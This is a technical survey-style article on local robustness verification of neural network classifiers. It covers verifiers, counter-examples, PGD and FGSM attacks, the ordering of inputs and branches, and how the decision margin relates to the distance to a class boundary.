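# Choosing Starting Inputs for Local Robustness Verification to Find Counter-Examples Sooner

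## Local robustness, verifiers and counter-examples

Local robustness verification means either proving that a neural network gives the same answer for every input close to a chosen one, or finding a nearby input where the answer changes. It matters because networks that classify images or advise aircraft can react wrongly to input changes that a person would hardly notice. Testing cannot rule out such failures, because each test runs the network on a single input, and even a small neighbourhood of that input contains more points than anyone could try. A verifier, the program that carries out the proof or search, covers the whole neighbourhood. However, a single check can take anything from seconds to days, and someone has to choose which inputs to check around.

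### Classifiers and the ball around an input

A classifier with $n$ inputs and $m$ classes is a function $N:\mathbb{R}^n\to\mathbb{R}^m$. For a picture, the $n$ inputs are pixel values. The $m$ outputs are logits, raw scores with one for each class, and the class with the largest logit is the network's answer, written here $C(x)=\arg\max_i N_i(x)$. (The gap between the largest and the second largest logit is the decision margin at $x$.) Between input and output lie layers of nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and in the hidden layers applies an activation function to the result. Much of the work on verification concerns one such function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

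$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z).$$

A ReLU node is active when its incoming sum is positive, and it then outputs that sum unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. When the set of active nodes is fixed, the network is a linear function, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear. The difficulty is that $k$ nodes allow up to $2^k$ patterns of active and inactive nodes, and each pattern can give a different linear piece.

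Distance between inputs is usually measured with the maximum norm, $\|x-x_0\|_\infty=\max_i|x_i-x_{0,i}|$, which is the largest change in any coordinate. The ball of radius $\delta$ around an initial input $x_0$ is then a box in which all coordinates can change by up to $\delta$ at the same time. For colour images, common radii are 2/255 and 8/255, which correspond to two and eight steps on the 0–255 scale of each colour value.

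Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network $\delta$-locally robust at $x_0$ if

$$\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\delta\;\Rightarrow\; C(x)=C(x_0)\qquad\text{for every } x.$$

An input in the ball that the network assigns to a different class than the center is a counter-example, or adversarial example. Local robustness does not require the class to be correct, so a network that classifies a handwritten 4 as a 9 throughout the ball is locally robust there. Some definitions do require the correct class everywhere in the ball, including the one in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026).

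Global robustness requires any two inputs within $\delta$ of each other to receive the same class. In *Boosting the Robustness Verification of DNN by Identifying the Achilles's Heel*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2018) consider this almost impossible. A single pair of points within $\delta$ of each other but on opposite sides of a class boundary violates it, whereas local robustness can hold at any input farther than $\delta$ from every boundary.

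### SAT, UNSAT and unsolved

The user of a verifier hands it the negation of the property. With $c=C(x_0)$, the query reads: is there an $x$ such that

$$\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad N_j(x)>N_c(x)\ \text{ for some class } j\neq c\,?$$

SAT, short for satisfiable, means that a counter-example exists, and the verifier returns it. UNSAT means that none exists, which proves local robustness at $x_0$ for this $\delta$. If the verifier runs out of time or memory first, the query is unsolved.

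Anyone can confirm a SAT answer by running the network on the returned input, but an UNSAT answer has no such quick test, so the user must trust the verifier's arithmetic. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their program cannot strictly guarantee its proofs because it uses rounded numbers for speed. Rounding can also make it unclear whether an input very near a class boundary is a counter-example. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers of this yearly contest therefore rerun every submitted counter-example in one fixed software environment. They require it to lie exactly inside the permitted region, and they put those whose outputs miss the required condition by no more than $10^{-4}$ into a separate category.

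### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A complete verifier always reaches SAT or UNSAT given enough time and memory. Many later tools descend from Reluplex, the 2017 program of Katz and colleagues. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, since everything in the query is linear except the ReLU nodes and the choice among rival classes. Reluplex represents each ReLU node by two variables, one for the incoming sum and one for the outgoing value, and at first allows pairs that violate $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. It then repairs variables that lie outside their bounds, followed by the mismatched pairs. After five attempts to repair the same pair, it splits the problem into two cases, one where the node is active and one where it is inactive. An assignment that satisfies every constraint is a counter-example, and the answer is UNSAT if every case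 ends in contradiction. Splitting on all $k$ ReLU nodes could produce $2^k$ cases, but on networks with 300 ReLU nodes Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of them settled the rest.

The best-performing tools of 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, combine bound propagation with branch and bound and run on graphics processors. For each rival class $j$ such a tool computes a lower bound on $N_c(x)-N_j(x)$ over the whole box. If the sum entering a ReLU node ranges from $l<0$ to $u>0$, the bent graph of the ReLU lies between two straight lines,

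$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

The tool replaces the ReLUs with these lines and works backwards from the output to the input, which yields one linear function $a^\top x+b$ that is never above $N_c-N_j$ in the box. Its minimum there is $a^\top x_0+b-\delta\|a\|_1$. If that number is positive for every rival class, the proof is done. Otherwise, the tool branches, either by cutting the box in two or by treating one ReLU node as active in one branch and inactive in the other, and computes the bounds again. Smaller parts usually give tighter bounds. The tool discards parts with a positive bound and keeps dividing the rest until none remain (UNSAT) or it finds a counter-example in one of them (SAT). *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains the version of this method in α,β-CROWN,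 a leading verifier that can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

An incomplete verifier computes such bounds but does not branch to the end. It never certifies a false property, but it may return "unknown" for a true one. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example of how the bounds become loose. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ range over $[-1,1]$, and let $y_1=x_1+x_2$, $y_2=x_1-x_2$ and $z=y_1+y_2$. Since $z=2x_1$, its true range is $[-2,2]$. A method that propagates plain intervals finds that $y_1$ and $y_2$ each lie in $[-2,2]$, ignores the dependence between them, and concludes that $z$ lies in $[-4,4]$. If the property to prove were $z>-3$, it would hold for every input, but the interval method would still return "unknown". The verifier cannot report a violation in such a case either. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) note in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*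 that a point satisfying the loosened constraints may be inconsistent with the true activation functions, so that no run of the actual network produces it.

### Why exact answers are slow

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues argued this by translating 3-SAT, a classic hard problem about logical formulas, into a network and a property, so that a suitable input exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in the proof and repaired them. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Their repair makes plain where the difficulty sits. Given a list of which ReLU nodes are active, what remains is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time; the hard part is finding the right list. It follows that the problem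 is easy, in this technical sense, for networks whose number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed limit. (Strictly, NP-completeness belongs to the question whether a counter-example exists. Proving a property for every input is the mirror-image problem and is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes.)

No known algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time on every network, and few researchers expect one. A complete verifier's running time can grow exponentially with the number of undecided ReLU nodes. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo et al., 2025) studies the related question of whether a network's output is ever positive. It shows that simple enumeration, whose running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, is essentially the best possible method if 3-SAT takes exponential time. *Random Parameter Noise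 Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that adding a little random noise to the weights does not remove the hard cases, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms.

These results all concern worst cases, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Measured running times give a better idea of how hard typical networks are. Ladner and colleagues report a run of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness checks for six image classifiers, trained with the aim of making them provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, 2,994 checks timed out, about 5% overall and 14% for the worst network. Those checks alone took nearly 35 days of running time and ended without a proof or a counter-example.

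### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack needs much less computation than a verifier. It searches for a counter-example by following the gradient of a loss $J(\theta,x,y)$, a number that grows as the network with weights $\theta$ fits the label $y$ less well at $x$. A successful attack gives the user the same kind of evidence as a SAT answer, but a failed attack does not rule out a counter-example.

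The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, takes a single step:

$$x'=x_0+\delta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x_0,y)\big).$$

FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because, if the loss were linear in $x$, moving every coordinate by the full $\delta$ in whichever direction raises the loss would give the largest possible increase within the box. For images, some implementations, such as the one in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019), also clip the result to the permitted range of pixel values.

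Real networks bend within the box, so one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many short ones and recomputes the gradient each time. With step size $\alpha$ (unrelated to the slope in the ReLU bounds), the update is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B_\delta(x_0)}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection back onto the ball; in the maximum norm it just resets any coordinate that has strayed more than $\delta$ from $x_0$ to the nearest permitted value. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), which credits the method to Madry and colleagues, names the repeated steps and the random starting points as the reasons why PGD finds far more adversarial examples than FGSM. How hard to try is up to the user. The 2019 experiments used ten steps, while the designers of one competition benchmark ran 100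 steps from each of 1,000 starting points in order to weed out inputs with easy counter-examples. Even great effort proves nothing when it fails, and another benchmark in the same competition contains counter-examples that its designers planted where PGD has difficulty finding them.

### The test beds and the choice of input

The experiments repeatedly use three test beds. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU nodes, that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These networks choose the output with the lowest score rather than the highest, so comparisons between scores are reversed. MNIST contains small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixel values each. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 3,072 input values each.

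On one ACAS Xu network with $\delta=0.1$, Reluplex took 135 seconds to find a counter-example around one input and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, to prove that there was none around another. Feng and colleagues likewise observed that UNSAT answers generally take much longer than SAT answers. Someone looking for counter-examples who starts with the second input would therefore spend four hours without finding one. An image test set offers thousands of possible starting inputs, and the continuous input space of ACAS Xu offers infinitely many. When time is limited, the problem is to choose which inputs to verify first.

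## What the initial input decides

In a robustness query, the initial input $x_0$ determines both the centre of the ball and the class $C(x_0)$ that every other point in the ball must share. Changing $x_0$ therefore creates a new query, and the answer may change even if the network and radius stay the same.

Two other choices about where a search starts are easy to confuse with the choice of $x_0$: the point from which an attack takes its first step, and the class or branch that a verifier examines first. These can affect how soon the search finds an answer, but not whether the ball around $x_0$ contains a counter-example.

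### Where an attack starts

In the PGD update, the superscript counts steps. The attack starts at $x^0$, which may be any point of the ball, while the centre $x_0$ stays fixed. Users commonly repeat the attack from several random choices of $x^0$, because the loss can stop rising before the class changes, and a run from another point may avoid this. The 1,000 restarts per image in the competition benchmark mentioned earlier are all searches of the ball around one initial input. If that ball contains no counter-example, every restart fails, and the user has to move $x_0$ or enlarge $\delta$ to find one.

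### Which class or branch comes first

In a ten-class problem, nine rival classes could displace the original one. In *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Guo, Wan and colleagues split the check into nine smaller ones, each testing whether the ball contains an input that the network assigns to one particular rival. The whole check is SAT as soon as one such input is found, and UNSAT only when every rival has been ruled out. Starting with the rival most likely to yield a counter-example can therefore produce a SAT result sooner, and they call this approach eager falsification.

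The class with the second-highest score at $x_0$ is not always the right candidate. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a network assigns an image of a 7 a probability of 72% for class 7, 15% for class 3 and 6% for class 9. At one radius, their method ranks class 3 first, in line with these probabilities. At a larger radius it ranks class 9 first, and at a smaller one it rules out all nine other classes.

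Their ranking takes the radius into account by using bounds over the whole ball. Let the score of the original class $c$ lie between $l_c$ and $u_c$ in the ball, and that of a rival $j$ between $l_j$ and $u_j$. The "label affinity" of the rival is

$$A(j,c)=\begin{cases}u_j-l_c & \text{if } u_j\ge l_c,\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the original class scores between 1 and 14, and three rival classes score between 4 and 24, between −4 and 8, and between −11 and 0. Their affinities are then 23, 7 and $-\infty$. The verifier starts with the first rival, which can reach 24, and skips the third, whose maximum of 0 cannot exceed the original class's minimum of 1.

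Guo and colleagues added the method to four verifiers and tested them on the first 100 MNIST test images. The largest speed-up, 218-fold, was on a convolutional network that was robust around all 100 images at the radius tested. The bounds excluded every rival class in advance, so the total time fell from 2,362 seconds to less than 11, including sorting. This speed-up therefore has little to do with finding counter-examples early. Neurify, one of the four verifiers, already discards impossible classes, so its gain of at most 4.55-fold comes from the order alone. At large radii there was often no gain, because many rivals then have counter-examples and almost any order finds one early. Loose bounds can also make the ranking inaccurate. On one network, at one radius, the fourth-ranked rival produced more counter-examples than the first.

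Branch and bound offers a similar choice, since the tool has to decide which undecided part of the problem to divide next. A plain version handles the parts in the order in which it created them. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, rank them by how likely each is to hold a counter-example. If the lower bound $\hat p$ for a part is negative but the tool has not found a genuine counter-example there, the part receives the score

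$$\lambda\,\frac{\text{depth}}{K}+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\hat p}{\hat p_{\min}},$$

where the depth is the number of ReLU nodes that earlier splits have fixed as active or inactive, $K$ is the number of all ReLU nodes, and $\hat p_{\min}$ is the most negative bound. The default weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. A strongly negative bound suggests a real violation. Depth counts because the tool approximates fewer nodes in a deep part, so a negative bound there is less likely to be a product of loose approximation.

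This kind of score can be wrong, and a tool that always follows it may spend its time searching the wrong branch. Fukuda and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly follows the high scores but also returns to neglected branches. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, their program ABONN solved 397 of 552 checks, compared with 230 for the plain order. The gain came entirely from the three CIFAR-10 networks. On the two MNIST networks, ABONN solved 149 checks and the plain order solved 154.

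*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) keeps the score but replaces the tree search. Its program, Oliva, has two variants. The greedy variant always takes the most suspicious branch. The other imitates simulated annealing and is freer to take less suspicious branches early in the run than later. The greedy variant solved 539 of 690 checks, while the plain order solved 276, including only eight that the greedy variant did not solve. The largest speed-up was about 80-fold and the median about 2.2-fold. The checks were fairly difficult, because Zhang and colleagues adjusted the radius for each image until the plain method had to branch.

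Most of Oliva's speedup came on checks that ended in a counter-example. When no counter-example exists, the tool has to clear every part regardless of order, and on such checks Oliva and the plain method took about the same time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reordering does little harm even if it does not help. That holds for the typical check, but in the worst case on an MNIST network, Oliva took roughly fifty times as long as the plain method.

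At least one general tool, ACT, uses a search that draws on both eager falsification and the tree search of Fukuda and colleagues. It came tenth of thirteen in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. That is poor evidence against ordering, because the competition gave no bonus for speed and a tool's rank also depends on its other components.

### Different inputs, different verdicts

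All these methods begin after the user has fixed $x_0$. A small pilot study by Feng and colleagues shows how much depends on that choice. They picked one ACAS Xu network at random, generated 100 random inputs, and used Reluplex to check local robustness around each input at five radii. At every radius, the SAT answers were concentrated among inputs with a small decision margin. SAT answers came faster than UNSAT answers, but they could still take anywhere from seconds to hours.

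The pilot covered only one network and 100 inputs, so its evidence is limited. Feng and colleagues present the margins as box plots, from which they removed the most extreme 2% to 4% of the points. The plots show a tendency but do not establish a threshold below which counter-examples become certain. The pilot does show that the network and the radius alone do not determine the verdict, since some inputs gave SAT and others UNSAT for the same network and the same $\delta$.

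A yes-or-no verdict at a few radii also doesn't show how close each input was to getting the other verdict. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) instead measured the largest radius at which a complete verifier can still prove robustness around a given input. This radius, which they call the critical ε value, approximates the boundary distance from below. When the radius grows, the new ball contains the old one, so the verdict can switch from UNSAT to SAT but never back. Their method can therefore use binary search to narrow down the radius at which the verdict switches.

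They divided the range from 0.001 to 0.399 into steps of 0.002 and ran two queries at a time, each with a limit of one hour of processor time. If the query with the larger radius returns UNSAT, the program stops the smaller-radius query because it is no longer needed. If the smaller radius gives SAT, the program stops the larger-radius query for the same reason. The main experiment covered 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks and the first 100 images of the training and test sets. Excluding the images each network misclassified left 2,301 pairs of network and image. Time-outs and other failures widened the result in only 61 of them.

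The values differ greatly between images, and their distribution shows how often a given radius leads to a counter-example. At a radius of 0.012, the verifier proved robustness for 93% of the training images on the network that Bosman and colleagues call relu_4_1024, and for 100% on the one they call net. At 0.04, the figures were 66% and 49%. Someone picking images at random would therefore need about 14 checks on average to find a counter-example for relu_4_1024 at the smaller radius, and about three at the larger one. For net, random picks from this sample would find none at the smaller radius and would take about two checks at the larger one. Choosing the input well therefore helps most at small radii, where counter-examples are rare.

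For 11 of the 12 networks, the measured radii were compatible with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve and a minority of inputs tolerate much larger perturbations than the rest. This support is modest because a test on at most 100 images per set can easily miss a deviation. Bosman and colleagues discuss a related study by J. Liu and colleagues, which reported normal distributions for some networks, but its radii were approximations from an incomplete verifier. Most of the adversarially trained networks that Bosman and colleagues later examined did not fit a log-normal distribution. The distributions for training and test images showed no statistically significant difference for any of the 12 networks.

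Networks agree only moderately on which images are fragile. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by critical radius on each network and correlated the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. Networks of similar design tended to agree more, with a maximum of 0.82 on training images, while relu_4_1024 and net reached only 0.18. For another pair, the correlation dropped from 0.74 on training images to 0.27 on test images. Bosman and colleagues suggest that training on the same images makes networks similarly robust on those images, and that this similarity carries over less to new ones. A list of fragile inputs from one network is therefore a reasonable first guess for another, but an ordering meant to save time should come from the network under test.

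### The cost of an unlucky choice

The choice of input also affects the running time, and faster verifiers have not removed the differences. The 60,000 checks with α,β-CROWN mentioned earlier, each limited to 1,000 seconds, make this plain. Each of the six networks went through 10,000 test images at one fixed radius, so within a network only the image varied. (TinyImageNet consists of colour photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes.)

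| Images and radius | Network | Time-outs in 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 401 |

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verification timed out more than twice as often on the wide network as on the narrower one. At 8/255, width made practically no difference. Time-outs were less frequent at the larger radius, but the networks for 8/255 were trained separately for that radius, so this does not mean that larger balls are easier to verify.

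Ladner and colleagues explain that the designer of the benchmark sorted all checks by running time into four groups: up to 10 seconds, 10 to 100 seconds, 100 to 1,000 seconds, and time-outs. Every network had checks in all four groups. With the same network, radius and verifier, a user can therefore get an answer within 10 seconds for one image and still have none after 15 minutes for another.

### Selecting, sampling and generating inputs

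There are three ways to obtain initial inputs, and they can give different results for the same network. The most common is to select them from a dataset. Guo et al. and Bosman et al. used the first 100 images for their MNIST experiments, an arbitrary choice that does not deliberately favour easy or hard cases. Competition benchmarks usually filter their inputs. The benchmark just described has 60 checks, ten per network, and its designer drew three of every ten from the time-outs. Time-outs therefore make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the checks from which it was drawn.

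Filters also change the share of SAT answers. For a benchmark on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the designers removed images that a fast bounding method could verify. They kept some with known counter-examples, about 18% of the total, to catch verifiers that wrongly report UNSAT. In the same team's benchmark with 1,000 PGD restarts, hardly any SAT cases should remain. Neither share is an estimate of how often the network fails on ordinary images. Bosman and colleagues had a CIFAR-10 network on which few checks finished. They chose not to add images just because a verifier could handle them, since this would have skewed the distribution towards easy cases.

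Random sampling from the input space requires no dataset. It suits ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and Feng and colleagues used it for their pilot. It works badly for images, because 784 independently drawn pixel values almost always look like noise rather than a digit. Even for ACAS Xu, the share of SAT answers depends on the distribution the inputs are drawn from. Uniform sampling gives rare encounters between aircraft the same weight as common ones.

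The remaining option is to generate inputs with the desired properties. Feng and colleagues' method draws random inputs and keeps only those whose decision margin is below a threshold. These inputs are deliberately unrepresentative, so the proportion with counter-examples does not indicate the network's failure rate on other inputs. This does not matter if the only goal is to find a counter-example soon.

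Both selection and generation need a criterion that is quick to compute for each candidate. The boundary distance would be ideal, since it determines whether a ball of radius $\delta$ contains a counter-example. But the search by Bosman and colleagues took about 12 queries and three and a half hours of processor time per MNIST training image, far more than the single check it would help to schedule. On CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign images, complete verification took too much computation to yield reliable distributions. The decision margin requires only one run of the network.

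## Decision margin and distance to the decision boundary

Sorting inputs by decision margin saves time only if inputs with small margins also tend to lie close to a class boundary. This is not obvious, because the margin is a difference between output scores, while the boundary distance is a length in the input space. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* that the literature uses "margin" for both, although they are very different.

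### The two quantities

For an input $x$ with predicted class $c=C(x)$, the decision margin is

$$M(x)=N_c(x)-\max_{j\neq c}N_j(x).$$

The decision margin is zero when the two largest logits tie and positive otherwise. For the ACAS Xu networks, which select the output with the lowest score, it is the second-lowest score minus the lowest. Many authors use the true class instead of the predicted one, which makes the margin negative for misclassified inputs. The version used here needs no label, so it also works for randomly generated inputs.

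The boundary distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the class:

$$d(x)=\inf\{\|u\| : C(x+u)\neq C(x)\}.$$

The network is locally robust at $x$ for every radius below $d(x)$ and has a counter-example for every radius above it. At exactly $\delta=d(x)$, the verdict depends on how the network breaks ties. Sorting inputs by boundary distance, smallest first, would put all inputs with counter-examples ahead of the rest, whatever the radius. An attack that finds a counter-example at distance $t$ proves that $d(x)\le t$, and an UNSAT answer at radius $\delta$ proves that $d(x)\ge\delta$.

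### The argument from continuity

Feng and colleagues justify using the margin as a guide by arguing that inputs with a small margin tend to have counter-examples nearby. The outputs of a ReLU network depend continuously on its inputs, so a small change to the input may reverse the order of the two largest logits if they are nearly equal.

The first step is to show that ReLU is continuous. A function $f$ is continuous at $x_0$ if for every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$ there is a distance $\eta>0$ such that all inputs closer than $\eta$ to $x_0$ have outputs closer than $\varepsilon$ to $f(x_0)$. ReLU meets this condition with $\eta=\varepsilon$ because it never increases the distance between two numbers. It leaves the distance unchanged if both are positive, reduces it to zero if both are negative, and shrinks it if they have opposite signs, since the negative number moves up to zero.

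Multiplying a continuous function by a constant, adding two continuous functions, and composing them all preserve continuity. For $k\neq0$, $kf$ changes by less than $\varepsilon$ whenever $f$ changes by less than $\varepsilon/|k|$. A sum changes by less than $\varepsilon$ if each function changes by less than $\varepsilon/2$, so the smaller of the two input distances that guarantee this is sufficient. For a composition $f(g(x))$, the input distance that keeps $f$ within its tolerance becomes the tolerance for $g$. A ReLU network computes its logits using only these operations, constants and ReLU, so every logit is continuous.

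The argument first fails at the second step. Continuity limits how abruptly the logits can change, but the conclusion requires them to change enough within the ball to change the predicted class. For example, a network whose two logits are 0.001 and 0 for every input is continuous and has a tiny margin everywhere, yet it has no counter-example at any radius.

The margin between the original class and its rivals is continuous, so it must pass through zero on the straight line from an input to a counter-example. An input with a positive margin therefore always has some ball around it without counter-examples, but continuity alone does not give the size of that ball.

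Feng and colleagues claim only a tendency, so a contrived network does not refute them, but it does mean that the claim needs support from experiments. Besides the ACAS Xu pilot described earlier, they give an example from MNIST. On a network with a test accuracy of 98.02%, the images with the smallest margins were blurred or malformed digits that even a person would struggle to read. Such images plausibly lie near a boundary, but the example includes no measured distances.

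### The Lipschitz bound

The argument that ReLU is continuous also shows that the output of a ReLU node never changes by more than its input. Tracking how much each layer can amplify a change in its input gives a limit on how fast the logits can change. A function $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz if $|g(x)-g(x')|\le L\|x-x'\|$ for all $x$ and $x'$.

Suppose that every difference between two logits is $L$-Lipschitz. At $x_0$ the original class $c$ leads each rival $j$ by at least $M(x_0)$, so at any other input $x$

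$$N_c(x)-N_j(x)\;\ge\;M(x_0)-L\|x-x_0\|.$$

The right-hand side is positive as long as $\|x-x_0\|<M(x_0)/L$. No rival can catch up within that distance, and therefore

$$d(x_0)\;\ge\;\frac{M(x_0)}{L}.$$

Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, proves a local version of the guarantee. If the Lipschitz constant $L$ holds only within a distance $r$ of $x_0$, the guaranteed radius is the smaller of $r$ and $M(x_0)/L$. Other versions contain an extra factor because they bound the logits themselves. If each logit is $L$-Lipschitz, the top logit can fall while another rises, so the guaranteed radius shrinks to $M(x_0)/(2L)$. For Euclidean distance and a constant that covers the whole logit vector, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, obtain $M(x_0)/(\sqrt{2}L)$.

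The inequality guarantees that an input with $M(x_0)>L\delta$ is safe at radius $\delta$, so a user who knows $L$ can skip that input without running a verifier. It does not establish whether an input with a smaller margin has a counter-example. The bound therefore supports verifying inputs with large margins last, but it does not show that the inputs verified first are fragile.

Whether a margin counts as large depends on $L$. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound, states that a large margin gives no information about robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known and small. For example, if the logits are $Kx$ and $0$, the margin at $x=10/K$ is always 10, but the distance to the boundary is $10/K$, which is 0.01 for $K=1{,}000$ and shrinks toward zero as $K$ grows. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local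 Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that an input can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily low loss while the local Lipschitz constant is arbitrarily large. This result is weaker than the example because a large Lipschitz constant doesn't imply a nearby boundary, since the logits may be changing quickly in a way that widens the margin.

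Every ReLU network has some finite $L$, but the smallest valid value is hard to compute. It is easier to multiply the constants of the individual layers, but the product is usually far too large. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that, on an ordinarily trained network, using the product in place of the true constant made the guaranteed radius 39.9 times smaller. Using one constant for the whole input space instead of a local one shrank it by a further factor of 1.13. Even the local constant gave a radius 1.82 times smaller than the smallest perturbation that an attack found. Together these factors come to about 82. They are rough because Tsuzuku and colleagues had to approximate the true constants by the largest gradients they found.

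The largest of these losses hardly affects the ranking, because dividing every margin by the same $L$ leaves the order unchanged, however pessimistic $L$ may be. The order goes wrong when the logits change quickly around some inputs and slowly around others.

A related inequality requires no Lipschitz constant. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, show that if a perturbation changes the class, the margin was at most $\sqrt2$ times the Euclidean distance the perturbation moved the logits. They measured these distances on a calibration set under six mild changes, such as slight rotation, blur and JPEG compression, and used a high quantile as a threshold. A new image is certified if its margin exceeds the threshold. The probability that an image is certified and still changes class stays below a level chosen in advance,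 and this held in all 84 runs.

The certificate covers those six changes, not the worst case in a ball. Kalita and Singh also attacked images with PGD at a radius of 2/255 and tried to tell clean from attacked inputs by the network's highest class probability. The AUROC, which here is the chance that a random clean input gets a higher score than a random attacked one, was 0.37. Guessing would give 0.5, so the attacked inputs tended to be more confident. Yet an attacked input that has changed class lies within 2/255 of the original image, which the network puts in a different class, so its distance to the boundary is at most 2/255. Real networks can evidently be highly confident about inputs very near the boundary.

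### An example with two neurons

A network with one input and two ReLU nodes is enough to make the margin rank two inputs in the wrong order. Let its logits be

$$y_1=10\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad y_2=0.5\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The classifier predicts class 1 for positive $x$ and class 2 for negative $x$, so the decision boundary is at $x=0$. With $\delta=0.2$, two inputs compare as follows.

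| Input | Margin | Boundary distance | Ball | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=0.1$ | 1 | 0.1 | from −0.1 to 0.3 | SAT |
| $x=-1$ | 0.5 | 1 | from −1.2 to −0.8 | UNSAT |

If inputs are ranked by margin, the verifier starts with $x=-1$, where there is no counter-example to find. The gap between the logits changes at a rate of 10 on the right of the boundary and 0.5 on the left, so the smallest Lipschitz constant for the whole network is 10. The bound $M/L$ on the distance to the boundary is then 0.1 for the other input, which is exact, and 0.05 for $x=-1$, which is twenty times too small.

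### Dividing the margin by the slope

Dividing each margin by the slope at that input, instead of by one constant for the whole network, ranks the inputs correctly. The first input gets $1/10=0.1$ and the second gets $0.5/0.5=1$, which are their true distances to the decision boundary.

Elsayed and colleagues give the general formula. For the maximum norm it reads

$$\tilde d(x_0)=\min_{j\neq c}\frac{N_c(x_0)-N_j(x_0)}{\|\nabla N_c(x_0)-\nabla N_j(x_0)\|_1}.$$

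The reasoning resembles the last step of bound propagation. If the gap to rival $j$ were linear with gradient $a$, moving every coordinate by $t$ in the direction that shrinks the gap would reduce it by $t\|a\|_1$, so it would reach zero when $t$ equals the gap divided by $\|a\|_1$. For Euclidean distance, $\|a\|_2$ replaces $\|a\|_1$.

The formula takes the minimum over all rival classes because the runner-up's decision boundary may not be the nearest. If the runner-up trails by 1 and gains at a rate of 1, its boundary is a distance of 1 away, but a third class that trails by 2 and gains at a rate of 10 has a boundary only 0.2 away. Checking every rival requires a gradient for each class, which takes little computation with ten classes but more with a thousand. Elsayed and colleagues, who used the formula to train networks, included all nine rivals on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only the highest-scoring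 one on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Including more rivals on ImageNet increased the computation without improving the result.

For a ReLU network, the estimate is sometimes exact. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) compares the distance from the input to the estimated boundary with the distance from the input to the edge of its linear region, where the first ReLU node switches between active and inactive. If the estimated boundary is no farther away than the edge, the network is linear between the input and that boundary, and the estimate is the true boundary distance. This condition is easiest to meet for inputs very close to a boundary, which are the ones a search for counter-examples needs to identify.

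Beyond the edge, the slope can change. A formula in *Neural Expansion* (2026) shows what this does. Along a fixed direction, let $s$ be the rate at which the rival closes the gap at $x_0$, and let $e$ be the error of the linear approximation at the point where the two logits tie. The distance to that point is

$$t=\frac{N_c(x_0)-N_j(x_0)+e}{s}.$$

The estimate leaves out $e$. It is accurate when the error is small compared with the gap, but otherwise it can be too large or too small.

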